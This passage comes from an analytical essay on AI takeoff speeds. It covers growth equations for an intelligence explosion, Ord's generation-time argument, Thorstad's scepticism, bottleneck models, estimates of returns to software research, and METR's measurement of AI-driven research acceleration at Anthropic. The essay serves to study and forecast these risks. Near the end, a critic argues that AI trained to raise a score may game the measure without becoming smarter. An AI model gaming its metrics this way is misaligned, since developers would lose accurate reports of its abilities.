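The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, shows how much the length of a generation matters. Its factor reached about 1.0006, and the reaction doubled roughly every two minutes. A small share of the neutrons emerged several seconds late, which raised the average generation to around a tenth of a second and gave the operators time to control the reaction. Crossing the threshold therefore causes a sudden break only if generations are very short or the factor soon rises well above one. The factor might well rise for AI, since a better AI may be better at making improvements. A reactor has no equivalent of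 this, so the neutron example leaves out the most important part of Yudkowsky's argument.

He also argued from history that the mediocre stage would be brief. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own ways of thinking to being barely able to build AI, and 10,000 years is an instant in evolutionary time. By analogy, AI might go from mediocre to great at self-improvement in a month, or even an hour. But this argument depends on comparing the 10,000 years with the length of evolution, and they cover nearly all of the history of human technology.

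*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives a different reason to doubt the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. A reaction below the threshold dies out because neutrons get lost, but an AI that finds an improvement can keep it. In the essay's example, Elon Musk becomes immortal and replaces his brain with a computer that he can edit. He might take a year to find a change that makes him slightly cleverer. The second change could take longer, because he has already used the easiest idea, or less time, because he is now cleverer. He keeps improving indefinitely in both cases, but his improvement speeds up only in the second.

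Some people who expect a sudden takeoff have since put less weight on self-improvement. One of them conceded in a later discussion that he and Yudkowsky had probably confused the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds, such as whatever separates humans from chimpanzees. If so, self-improvement could enlarge a jump without causing it.

### The growth equation

Musk's two possibilities correspond to different values in the equation that researchers most often use for an intelligence explosion:

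rate of growth of A = k × A^p

Here A is some measure of AI capability, k is a constant, and the exponent p determines how much a higher A speeds up further growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes how A grows for different values of p. If p is zero, A rises in a straight line. If p is one, A grows exponentially, so every doubling takes equally long. If p is above one, each doubling takes less time than the last by a fixed proportion, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. A then passes every finite level by a particular date, where the curve has a vertical asymptote. Mathematicians call this a singularity.

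The table takes both k and the starting value of A to be one.

| Exponent p | Each doubling of A, compared with the one before | When A reaches the asymptote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takes twice as long | Never |
| 0.5 | Takes 41% longer | Never |
| 1 | Takes equally long | Never |
| 1.01 | Takes 0.7% less time | After 100 time units |
| 1.1 | Takes 7% less time | After 10 time units |
| 2 | Takes half as long | After 1 time unit |

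At p = 1.1, for example, the first doubling takes 0.67 time units and the second 0.62. The doubling times keep shrinking and sum to 10 time units. In general, the asymptote comes after 1/(p − 1) time units.

There is a threshold at p = 1, as Yudkowsky's neutron analogy implies, but crossing it changes little at first. After ten time units, A has multiplied by about 22,000 if p is 1 and by about 38,000 if p is 1.01. With p = 1.01, A has multiplied by more than 10^30 halfway to the asymptote, so it would almost certainly have met some physical limit by then. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. The equation is still useful if it describes a large part of the rise before it stops applying.

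A never skips a level on any of these curves. In this model, an intelligence explosion is very fast progress without a discontinuity, as AI Impacts noted in 2018 when setting out the argument it went on to reject.

### Where the exponent comes from

Economists have studied a similar equation for research in general. In Charles Jones's 1995 model, the rate at which technology improves depends on the number of researchers and on how much people have already discovered. Researchers duplicate one another's work, an effect economists call "stepping on toes", so doubling their number multiplies the rate of progress by only 2^λ, where λ (lambda) is at most one. New ideas also become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, an effect called "fishing out". Each doubling of the level of technology, A, makes the next doubling 2^β times as hard, where β (beta) is greater than zero.

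With a fixed number of human researchers, fishing out makes every doubling take longer than the last. AI changes this because better AI is also more researchers. Suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computers, and that A measures how efficiently it uses them. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. The research force then grows in step with A, which adds λ to the exponent:

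p = 1 + λ − β

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, doubling A makes research 1.52 times as productive by adding researchers, but 1.41 times as hard through fishing out. The next doubling therefore takes 7% less time than the last, and p is 1.1.

Most discussions of AI use a different number, the returns to software research, or r, which is how many times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the model, r equals λ/β, because λ/β doublings of efficiency use up the benefit of one doubling of effort. If r is above one, λ is larger than β, so p is also above one and progress accelerates. This self-sustaining acceleration from better software alone is called a software intelligence explosion.

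r and p pass 1 at the same point but otherwise differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2 and p is 1.1. If β is 0.3 instead, r rises to 2 but p rises only to 1.3. Ord's paper uses r for the exponent, which is p here, so a reader comparing it with other work could easily expect a much faster explosion than the model implies.

The model makes some generous assumptions, including that AI does the whole job as well as a human researcher and that copies of an AI are as useful as separate people. A commenter challenged the second assumption when Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini presented *Rebooting the singularity*, a defence of the intelligence explosion that he wrote with Tom Davidson. The commenter objected that identical copies share the same blind spots, and that five copies of ChatGPT do not produce ideas five times as good. Kirk-Giannini replied by imagining a machine that duplicates Ava,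 a talented researcher. Her copies could retrain and work on different problems, whereas a company that kept hiring would have to settle for weaker and weaker candidates. The commenter accepted this for a few copies but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory". In the model, this objection amounts to a low λ, at least when the number of copies is large.

The model is also conservative because AI in it becomes more efficient but not more intelligent, which is why Ord calls it a "labour explosion". Real AI systems doing research could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would wherever that brought better results.

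### Thorstad: why rapid growth usually ends

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, questions whether growth like this could last. He is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it surpassed people's by several orders of magnitude. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. A 1960 model fitted accelerating population growth with a hyperbola, the curve produced by p greater than one, and predicted an infinite population in 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and the world now has a little over 8 billion people.

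Thorstad's case relies heavily on "fishing out", in which new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs for every billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014 only because research effort rose eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so having AI do the research will not remove it.

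But the growth equation already includes fishing out, and progress still accelerates if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. A commenter on *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper, made this point against a blog post in which Thorstad had argued that progress must slow because each doubling is harder than the last. Moore's law is an example. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. Output therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, which corresponds to an r of around 5. So even with the declining productivity in Thorstad's own example, there would be an explosion if AI researchers multiplied as fast as transistors did and nothing else held them back.

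In that case, factory costs would hold them back, since each new generation of chips also needs a more expensive factory. AI software has its own r, and researchers still disagreed in 2026 about whether it exceeds one.

Thorstad is more persuasive when he criticises earlier arguments that growth would accelerate. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom modelled an AI's rate of improvement as the effort applied to improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to improve. In one case he considered, effort is proportional to the AI's intelligence and recalcitrance is inversely proportional to it, which makes p equal to two. To support falling recalcitrance, he supposed that AI capability had been doubling every 18 months, about as Moore's law and better software would suggest, under roughly constant effort. The eighteenfold rise in semiconductor research shows that effort was far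 from constant.

The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a modest gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of the field, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Many people may also have been as intelligent as Turing but unable to design a computer.

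Thorstad's other main argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. Transistor counts rose 33-millionfold in 50 years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

This depends on how one measures intelligence. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 50 points a year improves linearly in rating, but its odds improve exponentially, by about a third each year. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who is also sceptical of an intelligence explosion, made the same point against those who expect one. Exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight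 line on a logarithmic scale, so calling it exponential may reflect the choice of scale more than the AI. The shape of a curve therefore can't settle the matter for either side.

Ord shows that an asymptote is harder to remove by changing the measure, because if A becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm. But some other changes of measure can remove it. Engineers rate machines by the average time between failures, which becomes infinite if a machine stops failing, although its reliability has only reached 100%. The time horizon used by the evaluator METR has a similar weakness. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI completes half the time. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect performance on the kinds of computer work that METR tests, but it would not show that the AI could learn as efficiently as a person or do other kinds of work.

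*Rebooting the singularity* concedes part of Thorstad's case by separating a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one that is easier to defend. It argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety. Commenters under *Summary* disagreed about how much growth the hypothesis needs. One thought that a few days of explosive growth would be enough if AI surpassed people by the end of them. A defender of the paper answered that acceleration which soon ends is more like population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The first position is more relevant to whether AI would jump near human level, because progress that stops far short of a godlike intelligence could still take AI from below human ability to well above it too quickly for people to respond.

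### The last step of automation

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If a process has several parts and nine-tenths of it becomes instantaneous, the remaining tenth takes as long as before, so the whole process is at most ten times as fast. The general formula is:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the time that stays unchanged

Automating 90% of AI research, measured by the time it takes, would speed it up at most tenfold, and automating 99% would speed it up at most a hundredfold. Thorstad concludes that a single task that is hard to automate could hold up an intelligence explosion.

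People who expect a sudden break can use the same formula to argue that steady progress in automation would abruptly change the speed of research. Suppose that the automated share starts at 90% and rises by one percentage point a month. The maximum speed-up rises from tenfold to twentyfold in five months, then to a hundredfold in only four more. After ten months, all the work is automated and human speed no longer limits the process.

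Christiano argues that by the time people leave a process completely, they will be improving its output only modestly. Suppose the last task that a company still gives to a person takes one day in each research cycle. An AI that needs ten days for the task would lengthen the cycle, so the company keeps the person. The company switches when the AI needs slightly less than a day, which makes the cycle only slightly shorter. The cycle gets much shorter later, as the AI improves at the task. The company might even switch sooner and accept somewhat worse work, because waiting for the person delays the research so much.

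Removing the last person is therefore undramatic if AI gets better at the last task gradually, but the speed-up is still abrupt if AI goes from useless to excellent at it within a week. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* considers whether some part of AI research might be like this, so that only fully general AI could contribute much. It finds this implausible because interns do a large share of the work in many laboratories, even though they need a brilliant professor for some problems. Evidently, someone can be able enough to do two-thirds of research but not all of it.

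Removing people would also leave other bottlenecks, such as waiting for experiments to run and for new models to train. If this waiting takes up a tenth of the original research time and AI cannot shorten it, research can become at most ten times as fast.

### Generation time

Ord's main criticism of the standard equation is that it leaves out waits of this kind. The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain in A immediately helped to produce the next. But a better AI has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the time one full cycle takes the generation time.

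Microphone feedback works the same way. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps too short for people to notice. In AI development, a step may last months or years.

With a fixed generation time, an asymptote is impossible, because only a limited number of generations can happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, with p = 2 and a starting value and rate constant of one, the continuous equation makes A infinite after one time unit. If A instead rises by A² once per time unit, it goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is faster than any exponential, but A remains finite at every date.

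An asymptote requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, and quickly. If successive generations last one year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite in a finite time. If the first lasts a year and each later one lasts half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years, and A becomes infinite even if it gains only one point per generation. Ord proves that A becomes infinite in a finite time exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one, so larger gains cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

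In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described how AI that improves AI could produce a sudden break. If AI takes over the research behind Moore's law when computers need two years to double in speed, the AI researchers run twice as fast after the first doubling. The next doubling then takes one year, the one after that six months, and the whole infinite series four years. This can't happen with real chips, because building a factory takes time however fast its designers think.

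Ord finds that even in continuous models, growth can be faster than exponential without having an asymptote. If A grows at a rate of A × log A, for example, its logarithm grows exponentially. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one contributed in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because they learned a little from one another. The standard equation doesn't cover this type of growth, which is faster than growth with p = 1 but slower than growth with any higher p. In models where each generation takes time, it is the normal result of an accelerating loop.

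Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops are short, as when an AI rewrites the software that connects it to its tools, which can take seconds. But Ord expects the gains from that to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. If generation time falls to some minimum and each generation improves A by a constant percentage, the explosion has several stages:

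- While people do the research, A grows exponentially at a human pace.
- As AI takes over, generations become shorter and growth accelerates.
- Once generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but much faster.
- As A approaches some ceiling, growth slows and the curve flattens.

The ceiling could be far below the greatest possible intelligence. Progress might stop at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind write in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that frictions usually bend such growth into an S-shaped curve well before it reaches an asymptote, but that nobody knows when this would happen to AI research.

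In Ord's stages, a sudden break is most likely while AI is taking over research from people. How abrupt the break is depends on how quickly automation spreads and how far the generation time falls. Christiano's argument implies that this period would be long enough to notice, because AI that is mediocre at research would shorten the generations before AI that is great at it arrives. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that the period would last years rather than weeks.

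Long generations could also produce something closer to a discontinuity than the smooth equation does. Suppose AI efficiency had been doubling every eight months, and developers then release a new generation every six months, with successive gains of 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 times. The fifth gain is 16 doublings. By AI Impacts' method, it puts AI about ten years ahead of the old trend in a single step, which is enough for a "substantial" discontinuity. But it is only half a year ahead of the pace set by the fourth release, which brought eight doublings in six months. A researcher could call this sequence either a discontinuity or steep but regular acceleration. Either way, as Ord points out, larger steps between releases would give society less chance to learn from AI of intermediate power.

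Even without an asymptote, AI research could still be fast and dangerous. If automation made it ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers make in a decade. A competitor six months behind would then lag by what used to be five years of progress.

AI Impacts had wanted to see models that allow very fast growth. Such models now exist, but whether they predict it depends on their inputs. Ord warns that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion, because high returns may later fall and low returns may later rise. Growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months would not show that an asymptote was coming, even if the pattern continued forever. Ord suggests asking leading AI companies to report their generation times, since shrinking times would be a more direct sign of an approaching explosion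 than capability scores alone.

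## How strong is the feedback loop in AI research, as measured so far?

Researchers have built several quantitative models of the kind AI Impacts asked for in 2018 and have begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. Their estimates fall on both sides of the point where the loop would sustain itself.

### Davidson's model of 2023

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, gave an early detailed model of this feedback loop. Its central quantity is "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. More effective compute allows AI to do more of the tasks in the economy and in AI research. AI then helps improve chips and software, which raises effective compute further. Tasks that AI cannot yet do limit the gains from those it can, because extra work on one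 task only partly makes up for a shortage of work on another.

Recent growth in effective compute would close the gap of about 10,000-fold in Davidson's three-year takeoff almost as quickly, without a powerful feedback loop. Computing power for the largest training runs has been growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Together they multiply effective compute about twelvefold a year, and at that rate a 10,000-fold increase takes 3.7 years.

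Growth like this relies on companies buying far more chips every year, so researchers have since asked whether better software alone could sustain an explosion on a fixed stock of computers.

### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider AI that can do all the work of AI research. They expect that soon after such AI exists, developers could run many more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, perhaps several orders of magnitude more. Progress would speed up immediately, but it would keep accelerating only if r, the returns to software research, were above one.

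One set of estimates of r compares the rate of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growth in the number of researchers. If both grow steadily, r is the ratio of their growth rates. The computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have doubled about every 9.7 months since late 2022. Dividing 9.7 by 8.4 gives an r of 1.15. The two periods barely overlap, which is a common weakness of these estimates.

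The raw ratio may also need adjusting in both directions. If a new algorithm halves the computing power needed for training, a developer can use the freed computing power to train a more capable model, which may help research more than two copies of the old one. Efficiency data don't include this benefit, so the true r could be higher. But some of the progress in those years came from researchers having more and more computers to experiment on, so r could be lower with a fixed stock of computers.

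Eth and Davidson concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, so an explosion could produce dramatically better AI within months. They considered two obstacles. A fixed stock of computers limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new model can take months. They argued that better algorithms have already made experiments and training runs more efficient, and could keep shortening them.

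Other researchers have made estimates from different data. Davidson and Thomas Houlden used data on computer vision, Ege Erdil and colleagues on chess programs, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill on both language models and computer vision. Karthik Tadepalli collected their results and added a new one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

| Estimate | Data | Central value of r | Range |
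|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI and computer science | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

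Most of the central values are above one, but four of the six ranges extend well below it.

### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, thinks a single number leaves out part of the problem. The usual model treats AI researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds implausible the model's implication that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

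In Tadepalli's alternative, research consists of many different tasks. "Capability" is the share of them that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" is how much work a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because each separately limits research.

The efficiency ceiling comes from the amount of labour available. If a company has 1,000 researchers and its computers can do the work of another 9,000, research can be at most ten times as productive as before, even if AI can do nearly every task. The capability ceiling comes from the tasks that only people can do:

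greatest possible gain in research output = 1 ÷ (human-only share of tasks)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ (sigma) measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. If σ is zero, the extra work doesn't help at all, and automating 90% of tasks raises output at most tenfold, as in Thorstad's bottleneck argument. With Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, and Tadepalli took the 0.61 from a model of AI's effects on the economy.

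To measure efficiency, Tadepalli combined four estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed result has fallen. Tadepalli gave half the weight to the cost of running open models on a test of graduate-level science questions. The combined rate of improvement is about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings, while staff at leading companies grew by 1.24 doublings a year. Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

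The four measures differ by more than a factor of ten, so the choice among them matters. Using running costs alone would give the highest returns, 1.36. Work by Gundlach and colleagues implies that improvements that help models of every size equally brought only a 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Using that rate alone would give the lowest returns, about 0.1, which is far too low for an explosion.

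No complete list of AI research tasks exists, so Tadepalli estimated capability from METR's time horizon, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023. The calculation has four steps:

- Each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This figure comes from the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests.
- Better software accounts for about 46% of the growth in time horizons, and larger training runs for the rest. Software therefore shrinks the human-only share of research by about 69% a year.
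- Shrinking that share raises the capability ceiling about 19-fold a year, or 4.28 doublings.
- Dividing by the 1.24 doublings in research staff gives capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

The first step relies on very few long tasks. Only 15 of the tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli had fitted the distribution to every task longer than one hour, the estimate would have been that each doubling automates about 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%.

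Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Both conditions held in 49%. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Only efficiency improved fast enough in 7%, and neither did in the remaining 7%. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations. The fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced no explosions, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

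Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to support such an estimate. The central estimate is also so close to the threshold that, in the model, a 6% cut in efficiency returns would prevent an explosion. Even without that cut, the acceleration would be gentle. With returns of 1.07, the growth rate would eventually rise by only about 5% each time cumulative research doubles, compared with 100% if returns were 2.

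The model counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers. It leaves out the computers that train new models and those that run experiments, which Tadepalli considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Including another bottleneck could only make an explosion less likely. Other omissions could lead the model to understate the chance of an explosion. It doesn't separately account for AI becoming better than any human at choosing what to investigate, which some forecasters expect to drive much of an explosion. It also assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks, so it doesn't suit a world in which AI has taken over research completely.

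### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied the missing bottleneck, computing power, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. A company with very many AI researchers can keep making progress on a fixed stock of computers if the elasticity is well above one, but at zero, extra researchers are useless without more computing power for experiments.

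Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers depending on how they measured computing power. Tadepalli gives their estimates as 2.58 when they counted all the computing power used for research, and −0.10 when they counted how many experiments on the largest models it could run. A negative value makes no economic sense here, but with a standard error of 0.18, the second estimate is effectively zero.

Suppose a company's research computing grows tenfold, but training its largest model also takes ten times as much computing as before. The first way of counting shows a tenfold increase in computing for research, while the second shows no change, because the company can run only as many full-size experiments as before. If the number of researchers has stayed about the same, the company seems to have moved heavily from people to machines under the first count, but to have kept them in fixed proportion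 under the second.

The right count depends on whether small experiments reveal what will work in large models. Researchers routinely try ideas on small models first, which favours the more optimistic estimate. But the transformer's advantage over older designs grew with scale, so small tests would have greatly understated its value. If the most important discoveries are like that, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for computers. Better algorithms would reduce the computing power each experiment needs, as Eth and Davidson argue, but not if developers use the savings to make their largest models larger.

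More historical data of the same kind may not resolve this, because computing power, model size and staff numbers have risen together. Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that the debate needs experiments.

### What the reported speed-ups count

AI companies now publish figures on how much AI contributes to their own research. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from low single digits to more than 80% between January 2025 and May 2026. The share of research and development that AI did with light supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Anthropic's staff have sorted research and development work into 378 categories and rated how automated each one is, but Tadepalli could not use the ratings because the company published only the totals.

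Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This is closer to a measure of speed-up than the share of work done by AI. Anthropic cautions that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Writing code is also only part of research. If it used to take a fifth of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would become about 21% faster.

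The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

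METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies to the extra 0.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

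Readers cannot check much of this. METR took no payment, but Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points to the redactions and to the timing, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. METR has also disagreed with the company. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

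An earlier METR experiment shows why companies' impressions need checking. In a randomised trial in early 2025, sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, with AI allowed on some and forbidden on others. They took 19% longer with AI, though they believed it was making them faster (METR, *June–August 2025 progress report*, 2025). The AI they used was much weaker than what companies use now. METR ran a larger study later that year, but says that the developers were selective about which tasks they submitted and that their reported times were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that AI abilities relevant to AI research and development have also become harder to measure.

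Benchmarks may exaggerate what AI can do in real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) examined AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it completes 80% of the time. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

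Tadepalli's calculation uses only the growth rate of the time horizon, so a gap in level would not affect the result. But at the central estimates, capability would no longer be sufficient for an explosion if the horizon for real research took more than about 450 days to double, instead of 131.

Even a reliable speed-up would not show whether the loop can sustain itself, because improvements may become harder to find faster than AI speeds up the search. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) explains that progress can accelerate in calendar time even while each comparable improvement takes more total work. Sunehag would count a system as recursively self-improving only if its successors need less work to make comparable further improvements. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving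 AI.

### Naam, Patel and the September warning

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam estimated that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is the level needed to sustain itself. Tadepalli's 95% interval for the tighter of the two conditions begins at 0.44, but the two calculations use different models, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Naam argued that each advance takes exponentially more resources than the last, so companies may need better AI just to keep up their present pace. Naam still expected very rapid progress and acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

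The essay also argued that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's report, published less than six weeks later, found a clear acceleration, but one year at about double speed is far from a runaway process. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, put more weight on METR's finding that no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns had yet appeared. He wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but allowed that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could still appear. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, had accepted in March that AI was improving itself but denied that this would lead to a fast takeoff.

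In a November essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted superintelligence by 2030. He expects AI to become very good at AI research before it is good at most jobs, because computers can check many research results. GPT-6 can solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but it cannot edit Patel's videos. Once a somewhat later system can do AI research well, he expects AI to progress as much in one year as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

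One critic replied that choosing a good measure is most of the work, because AI trained to raise a score may find ways to do so without becoming more intelligent. Patel (2026) answered in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters a new video game and how many open mathematical problems it solves. He added that advances in learning methods tend to spread to other tasks. Researchers developed the transformer for translation and the first reasoning models for mathematics and programming, and both proved useful far more widely.

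The objection also concerned data, because somebody has to collect the examples AI learns from. Patel replied that machine learning researchers had made most of the training data improvements he studied without expert knowledge of other subjects, so AI systems doing research could presumably do the same. His reply is convincing for existing text but less so for skills that people have hardly written down.

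In *The Goodhart Singularity: Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that nobody can become good at solving problems without a supply of them, and that the only source is slow and expensive contact with the real world. A data centre full of AIs doing research could then improve rapidly at programming and mathematics, but learn to run a factory only as fast as the factory operates. If Reed is right, the feedback loop might be strong enough for explosive progress in subjects where a computer can check the answers, but too weak for it everywhere else.

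On 28 September, more than twenty researchers warned of an intelligence explosion. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. According to Stan, they cited tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. They thought one developer could then run an AI workforce equal to millions of top human researchers. In one of their scenarios, a year of advances takes weeks.

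Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that the signatories called an explosion far from certain. They listed several things that could prevent it, including shortages of computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and long training runs. These are largely the obstacles that sceptics cite. The signatories argued that governments should prepare before anyone knows who is right, because there might be little time to act once an explosion began. The economist Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that safety debates should centre on this kind of event. In introducing Naam's essay, Smith had argued that AI would soon be superhuman in most respects with or without an explosion.

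### A faster trend or a broken one?

All of these models and forecasts describe acceleration rather than a discontinuity, though fast enough acceleration could look like one to people who see only occasional releases.

The table shows how far AI would get ahead of its old trend at several constant speeds. METR's estimate for Anthropic is 1.9 times the earlier pace. Patel's prediction works out to about six times that pace, since GPT-3 and GPT-6 were about six years apart. The most extreme scenario in the September warning fits a year's progress every four weeks, or 13 times the earlier pace.

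| Pace, compared with the old trend | Time to get ten years ahead of the trend | Lead gained between releases six months apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 11 years | 5 months |
| 6 times | 2 years | 2.5 years |
| 13 times | 10 months | 6 years |
| 21 times | 6 months | 10 years |

At the pace METR measured, no release would come close to the ten-year jump that AI Impacts required for a "substantial" discontinuity. If releases came every six months, research would have to run 21 times as fast as before for one of them to make that jump. At that speed, a year's progress at the old rate would take two and a half weeks.

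AI Impacts' condition is therefore partly met. Quantitative models now produce very fast growth from plausible inputs, so the group's 2018 expectation that this feedback loop would turn out like most others is now much less secure. But the same models produce a slowdown from inputs that are about as plausible. AI Impacts also asked for strong reason to expect the loop to persist, and a single year of faster progress at one company is not enough.

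The change would also look more sudden if companies delayed releasing their models. If a developer worked at 13 times the old pace and kept its models private for ten months, the public would see ten years of extra progress arrive in one day.

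## Would cheap copying and spare hardware cause a jump?

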